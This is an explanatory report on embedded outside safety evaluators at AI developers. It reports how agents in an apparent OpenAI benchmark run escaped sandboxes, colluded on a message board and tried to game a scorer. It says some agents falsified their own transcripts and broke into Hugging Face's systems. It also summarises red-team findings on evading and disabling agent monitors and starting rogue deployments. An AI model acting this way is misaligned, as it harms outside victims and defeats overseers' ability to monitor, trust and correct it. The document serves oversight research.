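# Small embedded safety teams inside AI companies: what they can oversee and what mandate they need

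## What is an embedded safety team, and why are AI companies admitting them?

An embedded safety team is a group of outside evaluators who work within an AI company, usually in its offices, and can inspect its internal systems and records and talk to its staff. The host companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have hosted such evaluators. The teams are small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, had six people at Anthropic in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

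The fullest definition is in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They say an embedded evaluator should see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, or what its senior alignment researchers see (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend). This is usually called "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, but those terms are imprecise because employees of a large company do not all see the same things.

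An embedded team's access matters more than its location. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work elsewhere with a remote employee's permissions. They prefer the company's office because evaluators there pick up context and can ask engineers questions right away, and because the company can keep sensitive material on its own machines instead of exposing it over the internet.

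### Employees, remote testers and inspectors

An embedded evaluator may see the same information as a company's own safety researcher, but works for a different employer. The researcher depends on the company for salary, promotion and permission to publish.

Outside testers have another employer too, but most work at a distance. They send prompts to a model through an API, an interface that lets one computer system query another, typically before the model goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues mention that some have also tested pre-release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and variants without the usual guardrails. Even then, testers learn little about the company around the model.

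Government inspectors have legal authority to enter the premises. Charnock and colleagues cite the US statutes and regulations under which officials examine banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. An embedded team enters an AI company with the company's agreement, on terms the two sides negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out the reviews, and CNA reports that this is a concern among experts.

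### Internal use as a source of risk

Much of the case for putting evaluators inside AI companies rests on internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including ones it never releases, in research, engineering and operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) made the case early, in a paper for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

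They argue that the most advanced AI system at any moment exists inside the company that built it before anyone else can use it. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a model that can do part of their work helps to build the next model. The leading company therefore pulls further ahead and has a reason to withhold its best system from customers and competitors. Some systems might only ever be used inside the company that built them.

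Stix and colleagues feared in particular that a model with hidden aims could gain resources and influence while helping to build its successors, or that a company could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing. They thought it plausible that developers ran internal systems with incomplete guardrails and little scrutiny. They conceded that there was no public evidence for or against this, but that lack of evidence was part of their complaint.

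The examples of internal AI use given in 2025 were fairly modest, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. But by September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. Developers now run many of their models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools instead of answering one question at a time. Charnock and colleagues list agents that write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate or monitor other models. METR had already treated these agents as a risk in their own right. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which each company gave METR access to its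 most capable internal models.

A test of the finished model reveals only part of this risk. Suppose a tester finds that a model sometimes tries to get round a restriction. How dangerous that is depends on facts about the company:

- **How it monitors its agents.** Agent monitoring records and screens what agents do and flags harmful actions. An evaluator needs to know whether it covers the places where agents do consequential work, whether it flags reliably, and whether a person reads the flags and acts on them.
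- **How it restricts them.** The same model can do little harm in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and a great deal with credentials for live systems. The tester who queries it remotely does not know which permissions it holds at work, or whether the sandbox really is sealed.
- **How it trains them.** The finished model is the last of many checkpoints. Its good behaviour on a test does not reveal whether an earlier version deceived its trainers or learned to cheat on its tasks, or what the company did when it noticed.

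Charnock and colleagues think a replica of a developer's internal systems would be a poor substitute for the original, because remote testers could not easily verify that the two matched, and the original changes constantly as models acquire new tools and permissions. They point to METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, where METR found a weakness in the monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. One weakness at one company does not prove that remote testing must fail, but it does show that some faults lie in the systems around a model, where questioning the model would not expose them.

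### The four parts of a mandate

To oversee a company, an embedded safety team needs a mandate as well as access. The mandate defines what the team has authority to examine, report and demand. That authority may come from a contract, a public pledge or a law. Whoever writes the mandate has to answer four questions.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: to infrastructure (such as monitoring systems and training environments), to people, and to documents. An embedded safety team can have plenty of one kind and little of another. For example, it might receive thousands of agent logs but have no way to ask the engineer who built the logging system what the logs leave out.

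An embedded team may be allowed to publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. In the first case, the public never learns of the review. The developer will usually want the right to redact specified kinds of information before publication. Charnock and colleagues would define that right narrowly and leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

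An embedded safety team needs to know whom it may alert when a finding is too urgent or too sensitive to wait for a public report. Escalation means taking an unresolved finding to someone with more authority. That could be a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and, as a last resort, a government agency.

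A team's leverage is the consequences the developer would face for ignoring its findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer name a senior employee accountable for the response and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. That would make inaction visible, but the developer could still decline to act. Even a team that could see everything, publish freely and brief the board might still have no way to make the developer fix a fault.

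### From a suggestion to two pledges

The idea of embedding outsiders in AI companies predates the pledges that made it famous. A member of METR suggested it before any developer had tried it, during an online argument about Anthropic's safety policy. An Anthropic employee had doubted that any third party was yet able to carry out a strong audit. The METR member replied that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's shortage of staff, and that some kinds of oversight took little labour, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

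METR moved in that direction in stages. In October 2025 and March 2026, it published reviews of reports Anthropic had written about the risk of sabotage by its own models, so METR was still starting from the company's documents. Also in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's agent monitoring to find its weak points. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

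In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and a similar report about a Meta model followed in August. METR went into OpenAI that summer together with Redwood Research, which CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes as another safety non-profit. Harm from internal use had previously been a forecast, but these incidents had victims outside the companies, and politicians took notice. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that its failure demonstrated the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which one of his bills would require.

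Amodei published his essay three days later, on 12 September. He argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up, and he proposed three steps. The first is for each frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as completed models. The second and third steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and wrote of the first step: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." In a social media post about the essay, he called the access "permanent". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to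 the company* (Nolan, 2026) repeats that word.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He wrote that giving outside assessors "employee-like access is a great idea, and we will do the same", and promised more detail soon. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, which reproduces a Guardian report, quotes his reply.

The two pledges share a standard of access and differ in almost everything else. Amodei's states a purpose, extends to training and has no end date. Altman's is a sentence on social media, and its phrase "the same" could cover all of Amodei's terms or only the one about access. The commitment in Amodei's list also gives little detail on the other parts of a mandate. It has evaluators "report incidents" but doesn't specify to whom, or what happens if the company disagrees with them.

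### Why the companies agreed

Amodei wants embedded evaluators so that outsiders can verify a company's promises. If only the company can tell whether it has kept a promise to slow down, or to hold a model back until it is safe, competitors and the public have little reason to rely on it. He called embedded evaluators the key step in making such promises verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises a related reason that Anthropic gave later. The company wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its overseers know, but it cannot publish everything, since some of the information would help malicious users and some is a trade secret. It can instead share more with a few outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

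Companies also have self-interested reasons to admit embedded teams. Evaluators who find a gap in the monitoring early may spare the company an incident, and Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the Hugging Face affair. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy good practice to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over.

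A less flattering explanation is that admitting embedded evaluators costs a developer far less than slowing down. Amodei proposed them to check that companies pace themselves. By October, CNA was reporting that AI companies pitched outside evaluators as a guardrail that would let them develop the technology safely without slowing it. The two positions can be reconciled, because Amodei's pacing does not mean halting training. But a company that admits evaluators without changing its pace has taken only the first of his three steps.

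OpenAI was also under outside pressure by the time it named its evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control, and that OpenAI tied the new assessments to its commitments under a White House accord. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, and Transluce, a research organisation tasked with finding gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Critics immediately said the agreements were narrower than what Altman had promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen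 the relationships over time.

Companies also have reasons not to admit evaluators, who may take trade secrets with them or find something that damages the company's reputation or ends up in court. Charnock and colleagues point out that in a voluntary scheme, developers that take part bear these risks while those that refuse avoid them, which could discourage companies from joining or lead them to offer less access. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of refusing. In September, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier developers match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation.

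## What did the first embedded reviews find?

When Amodei and Altman made their pledges in September 2026, outside evaluators had already worked inside their companies three times. In March, METR tested Anthropic's agent monitoring. In late July and August, three investigators studied the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, while two other researchers tested OpenAI's agent monitoring. Each review had a narrow subject and an end date, so none was the permanent presence that Amodei later promised. They are still the best available evidence of what a few outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer.

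### One researcher at Anthropic

David Rein carried out METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic alone. He attacked a system that uses AI models to monitor the company's other agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer his questions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" without getting caught. A rogue deployment is a copy of a model running on the company's computers outside the company's control.

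Rein concluded that an agent could sometimes manage it, if it knew details about the monitoring that models usually struggle to guess. METR (2026) published his detailed findings in May. An agent could obtain a small amount of unmonitored computing power, too little to train a model but perhaps enough to run one copy of a large one. Anthropic could easily have shut that copy down, and Rein expected security work already under way to make this route unlikely.

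Rein also found faults in the monitoring. An agent could fairly easily keep most of its activity from being monitored. A separate bug left subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work, completely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of his discovery.

Rein also found a highly reliable way to fool the monitors almost at once, after correcting one mistake in his first attempt. Warning the monitor about this kind of attack did not help. He called it "a pretty severe vulnerability" because it alone could let a model get past all the monitoring that Anthropic does after the event. Simply disguising a harmful action worked less well than it once had. Rein thought that an AI researcher with no security background could easily have beaten the best monitors of six months earlier that way, but he estimated his own success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 at about 20 per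 cent, even when the model did not reason before answering.

Rein ran two tests of whether Anthropic's agents could have exploited any of this. In the first, he gave agents 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked them to sort the good from the bad. The best agent got 59 per cent right, a score that guessing would often produce on so short a test. A researcher who specialises in monitoring got about 90 per cent on a sample of 12. In the second test, Opus 4.6 had to devise its own ways of fooling the monitors. It succeeded only with hints, many attempts and full details of the monitor's instructions.

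Overall, Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but would miss others, including small acts of sabotage that prepare the way for larger ones. Much of his confidence depended on how little the agents knew about the monitoring. If they always had the monitoring code in front of them, or had trained on it, he would expect a misaligned agent to get away with critical exploits. His judgement applies to the agents of early March and may not hold for later ones. By September, METR was already evaluating Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Updates* page.

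Anthropic received a 26-page report and recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks, which it can use to improve its monitors. METR said Anthropic had patched some of the faults and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### What happened in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that most of the trouble began with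 agents that had unknowingly received one of these impossible tasks.

OpenAI already had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the internal service they installed software from, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the service and approved a restart on 7 July. It then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

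By the next day, some had discovered they could leave notes for one another through the same service. That evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help on what became the main message board, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, but the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would inspect the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not running.

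This mistake led the agents to look to Hugging Face for other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent became able to run its own code there. Agents then spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached private repositories and database records.

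Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, although their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the activity as outside their task. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

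Figures for the agents' traffic range from about 70,000 to 1.2 million, depending on whether each fragment of a file is counted separately. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries carrying the prefix that agents used to mark their posts. Most were fragments of files, which agents had to cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share. Together, the fragments make up about 6,000 files. The investigators also identified about 63,000 ordinary messages. Another few hundred files and few thousand messages, which they could not classify with confidence, bring the total to more than 70,000. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

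### Six days with the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would be enough. It also left out the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. OpenAI initially offered two days for the investigation. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

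The evidence was mainly transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80, then added about 200 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end of the first visit, the investigators had drafted a report but had little confidence in it, because they did not know how much evidence was missing.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more days in early August. To measure the gap in the transcripts, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts, on which the investigators had spent four days, covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

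OpenAI then used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board to assemble a broader set of transcripts, and gave the investigators two more days of access. They now had about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 99 of a fresh sample of 100 messages to an agent in the set, and estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators learned only on their last visit that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such falsifications. The agents had been trying to deceive the imagined scorer, and the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler falsifications designed to be harder to detect. A report written after the two days that OpenAI first offered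 would not have included these findings.

The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, but they overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. For example, when one attacker gave its malicious code an innocent-sounding description, the analysis agent failed to explain that this was deception.

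The choice of analyst was another difficulty, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught no analysis agent lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also judged that an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

The investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run the obvious experiment of putting the model back into a similar situation and changing one condition at a time. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

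OpenAI responded to many of those requests. Nine of its researchers spoke to the team at some length, and the company raised the speed limit on the team's analysis tenfold. It published its own account, which drew on the investigators' work, on 26 August, the same day as their report. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand and had no remit to check it.

### Two researchers and OpenAI's monitoring

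During that investigation, Rein was at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, doing much the same job he had done at Anthropic. They worked there from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's codebase, its internal documents, and its monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

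The reviewers estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The other 6 to 25 per cent was outside the monitoring system. The eligible share is an upper limit on what OpenAI could catch, because monitors can miss harmful behaviour in the traffic they do see.

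They also looked for ways an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They found one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored, and others that could have switched off monitoring for new agents. A different fault could in principle have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents escape their restrictions and do anything the person running them had permission to do. These were demonstrations of what an agent could do, and the published accounts include no claim that any agent had done it.

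OpenAI received a 61-page report and agreed to the publication of a broad summary. It said that it had patched every fault affecting the safeguards it uses and that the findings had helped it strengthen the system. Neither METR nor Redwood had verified the patches when the summary came out on 22 October. The testers had left ten weeks earlier, and they had assessed the monitoring only as it stood on or before their first day. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, so outside readers could learn a good deal about the monitoring as it stood in July but had to rely on OpenAI's word for any later changes.

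The arrangements that followed the September pledges have not yet added to these findings. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing from its standing team at Anthropic or from the assessments OpenAI had announced that month. On 20 October, METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers explain that they worked only from the company's document. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new arrangement, and they did not have the access that came with it. A METR review published in November covers the same risk report's section on automated research. The standing team had not been at work long enough for its lack of publications to mean much.

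### What depended on being inside

Some of Rein's discoveries at Anthropic required more inside knowledge than others. METR described faults as "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the infrastructure, which was true of many of them, but Rein thought many others were easy to guess. His way of fooling the monitors didn't require knowing how Anthropic worded their instructions, so a remote tester with permission to send material to the monitors might have found it. Finding the unmonitored computing power, however, required knowing how people and agents at Anthropic obtain computers for long jobs, and where on those computers the monitoring stopped.

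Rein's inside knowledge also gave him an advantage over the agents he was imitating, so a test like his can exaggerate the present danger. His tests of the agents themselves therefore mattered, because they showed how much Anthropic was relying on its models not knowing what he knew. Measuring this required both knowledge of the faults and access to the models.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had also investigated it. The company could see what happened on its own servers, and Wijk and colleagues relied on its timeline and OpenAI's for some of the technical details. But the message board and the agents' reasoning were on OpenAI's side. From these, the investigators could see that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that the attack was an offshoot of a much larger joint effort to cheat. Without that evidence, the break-in might have looked like an attempt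 to steal the answers to a test.

OpenAI could in principle have sent those files to an office elsewhere, but conversation with the people who had collected them would have been harder to replace. The investigators learned to distrust the first sample of transcripts by asking how OpenAI had chosen it, and they got a better one by going back repeatedly. Even on the premises, they did not have unrestricted access to the data and depended at each stage on OpenAI's willingness to supply more.

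The estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage required a different kind of access. Calculating the share of agent traffic that the monitors can see depends on knowing the total traffic, and only the company has that figure. An outsider could test how often a monitor recognises bad behaviour without discovering that a quarter of the agents' work might never reach it. Finding the weakness in Codex may have depended less on internal access, since OpenAI also offers Codex to customers, who can study it.

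### How many faults were left?

Both tests of agent monitoring found serious faults within three weeks, with one tester at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. This is good evidence that a very small team can be worth admitting. It does little to show that the systems were safe once the team had left, because a fault found quickly may be the only one or one of many.

Rein thought that Anthropic's system was closer to the second case. He suspected that it still contained something like 5 to 20 "basic" faults that agents could find and exploit. This was an expert's guess with no published method, but he had just spent three weeks searching the system. Software engineers sometimes improve on such guesses by having two people search the same system separately. The less their lists of faults overlap, the more faults are likely to remain. Rein worked alone at Anthropic, so there was no second list to compare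 with his.

The evidence so far about "one or two skilled people" comes from David Rein, who worked alone in the first exercise and with a colleague in the second. This limits how far the results can be generalised, because another tester might have found fewer or different weaknesses. However, some of the weaknesses were simple enough that finding them probably did not require exceptional talent, and Rein's comment about AI researchers without security experience supports this. The monitoring systems were also new, so later testers may have to work harder to find each weakness.

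The Hugging Face investigation provides no evidence for the count, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope. But it shows that a first look can mislead even capable people working on site. The investigators' early transcripts were genuine and contained plenty of striking behaviour, yet roughly 70 per cent of the attack activity was outside them. They discovered this by checking the sample against an independent record, the message board. A team looking for faults in a monitoring system has no such record of the faults it has missed.

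It is also unclear how well the repairs worked. Anthropic's 24-hour fix dealt with one bug and may not have removed the conditions that produced it. Rein warned that other errors might still be stopping Anthropic's monitoring from running where it should. At OpenAI, the outside evaluators had not checked the repairs to the faults they had reported.

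## How much can a handful of people examine?

One or two people found serious faults in the agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks. Showing that such faults are rare takes much more work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* METR's team there has six people, or one for every 5,000 agents.

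Anthropic relies mainly on other AI systems to watch these agents. An online monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint, this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human. These are the company's own figures, though Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

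Interviewing staff also takes time. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees. If six evaluators each interviewed one employee every working day, they would need 500 working days, or about two years, to interview everyone once.

The day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Global Security Mag published comments from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents. In security audits of large organisations, he said, two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He welcomed the team but wanted it to grow as the models became more capable.

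Krell's example shows why company size matters more for some tasks than for others. His two auditors did find problems. An evaluator needs to find only one instance of a fault to prove that it exists, and the company can then repair it. To certify that faults are rare, the evaluator has to know something about everything nobody examined.

Comparing six people with 30,000 agents also exaggerates the difficulty of finding faults, because the agents share much of their infrastructure. When David Rein found that Anthropic was not monitoring subagents, the finding applied to every subagent, and he did not have to read their transcripts one by one. But he could not have learned from the monitoring code how often subagents had misbehaved. That requires examining the records of what they did.

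### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the team reads a random sample of transcripts, each recording one agent's run, to find out how often agents do something seriously wrong. Let p be the share of runs that are bad and n the number of transcripts the team reads. The chance that any one transcript is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team's chance of seeing at least one bad run is therefore:

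1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the team examines n runs and finds no bad ones, it can still put an upper limit on how common bad runs are. The usual limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate p at which a sample of that size would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing no bad runs. For large samples this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

As an illustration, six people who each read 50 transcripts a day for 60 working days will read 18,000. If all 18,000 are clean, the upper limit is 3/18,000, or about 167 bad runs per million. The team's chance of seeing at least one bad run depends heavily on how rare they are:

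| Frequency of bad runs | Chance of seeing at least one in 18,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |

The team would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that occurs in 1 in 100,000. That would take 100 people the same 60 days. Whether it is worth doing depends on the event. A company can tolerate 167 agents per million cutting corners on a routine task, but it may not be able to tolerate even one that copies itself to a computer outside the company's control.

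The illustration overstates what the team can do. Reading 50 transcripts in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes for each. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation contained as much text as 10,000 novels, or nearly eight novels each. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every bad run they see. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to 333 per million.

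A further assumption is that every run has an equal chance of being sampled. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic went unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that produced the Hugging Face attack. A team that sampled only the traffic covered by those monitors could have read for years without finding any of the attacking agents.

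The attackers would have been easy to find in the right set of transcripts. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark joined the attack. Even if there were 100,000 agents, a random sample of 430 transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one attacker. Six people could read that many in a day and a half if each read 50 a day, but transcripts this long would take them much longer.

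Small samples also work well for checking whether a set of records is complete. The investigators at OpenAI could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to the transcripts they had, so they could already be fairly sure that most of the activity was missing. If the transcripts had covered half of the activity, three or fewer matches would have come up less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Letting AI read the rest

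A team that cannot read every transcript can have an AI model screen them all and pass on the suspicious ones. Suppose ten of a million transcripts are bad, and the model catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag eight bad transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The team has time to read 18,000 transcripts, so it can read everything the screener flagged and find all eight bad runs among them. If it had picked 18,000 transcripts at random instead, it would have had about a 16 per cent chance of finding even one. The false-alarm rate determines whether the team can keep up. At 5 per cent, the screener would flag about 50,000 transcripts. The team could read just over a third of them and would expect to find about three of the ten bad runs.

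Monitors can realistically catch 80 per cent of some kinds of misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which monitors caught 52 per cent of bad behaviour on average, and 80 per cent when they could also read the agent's reasoning. They also cite a test at Anthropic in which the company's training monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of known reward hacks, which are tricks a model uses to score well without doing the task properly.

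Companies usually screen in stages because running the best monitor on everything would be very expensive. They apply cheaper monitors broadly and keep stronger ones for riskier work. Each stage can discard something important. Anthropic's offline system passes about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts to a human. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring. Anthropic also occasionally changes filters without checking how much bad behaviour the new ones miss.

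An embedded team could check the filters by reading flagged transcripts that never reached a human. At the same reading speed, six people could read 3,000 of these in ten working days. If none contained anything serious, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of serious cases at one in 1,000. The filters could still be discarding up to about 100 serious cases a week, twice as many as humans now see.

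Screeners usually miss bad runs for a reason, so the chance of catching one is not always the 80 per cent assumed in the million-transcript example. If a screener cannot detect a particular disguise, it may miss every agent that uses it, and a hit rate averaged over many kinds of misbehaviour will not reveal this. A second screener helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two screeners each miss 20 per cent of bad runs independently, only 4 per cent will get past both, but if they miss the same runs, 20 per cent still will.

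This is a serious concern when the screener and the agent are similar models. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, said the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. In one case Albergotti describes, an analyst was too lenient about an attacker's use of stolen credentials. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

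An agent may also learn what the screener looks for. In a further test of Anthropic's training monitors, a model repeatedly revised its reward hacks to escape detection, and about 40 per cent of the hacks ended up below the threshold for concern. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial. Even so, a hit rate measured on agents that are not trying to hide may overstate how often the screener catches agents that are.

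The team can look for the screener's mistakes by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag, but rare mistakes are as hard to find as rare bad runs. In the million-transcript example, the screener missed only two. If the team spent its whole 60 days reading unflagged transcripts and found no misses, it still could not rule out a rate of 167 misses per million. The team could instead plant transcripts it knows to be bad and count how many the screener catches. This is much more efficient, but it tests only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of.

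People therefore still need to read some transcripts themselves. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their instructions to the AI analysts, but believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. The writer Robin Sloan says that people who read documents themselves think of new questions. A researcher who reads only an AI's summary of an agent's run may miss an odd detail that would have changed the investigation.

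### Choosing where to look

The team is more likely to see a bad run if it concentrates on runs in which an agent could do the most damage. Charnock and colleagues single out agents with access to sensitive data, live systems, training infrastructure or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Suppose that one in every 100,000 runs is bad, and that the riskiest tenth of runs contains nine-tenths of the bad ones. If the team reads all its 18,000 transcripts from that tenth, its chance of seeing a bad run rises from 16 to 80 per cent.

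This works only if the team knows where the risk is. If the tenth it judges riskiest contains just 5 per cent of the bad runs, the chance falls to 9 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random. A team can limit this danger by doing half its reading in the risky tenth and spreading the other half over all runs. It would then have a 59 per cent chance if its judgement was right and 13 per cent if it was wrong. It should also check how the company decides which runs are risky, because a bad rule could send dangerous work to the weaker monitors.

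Staff can also tell the team where to look. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site reviewers things they would not put in writing, including concerns they have not raised with management. One good tip can save weeks of reading. If an engineer mentions that an experiment behaved strangely, the team can read every transcript from it.

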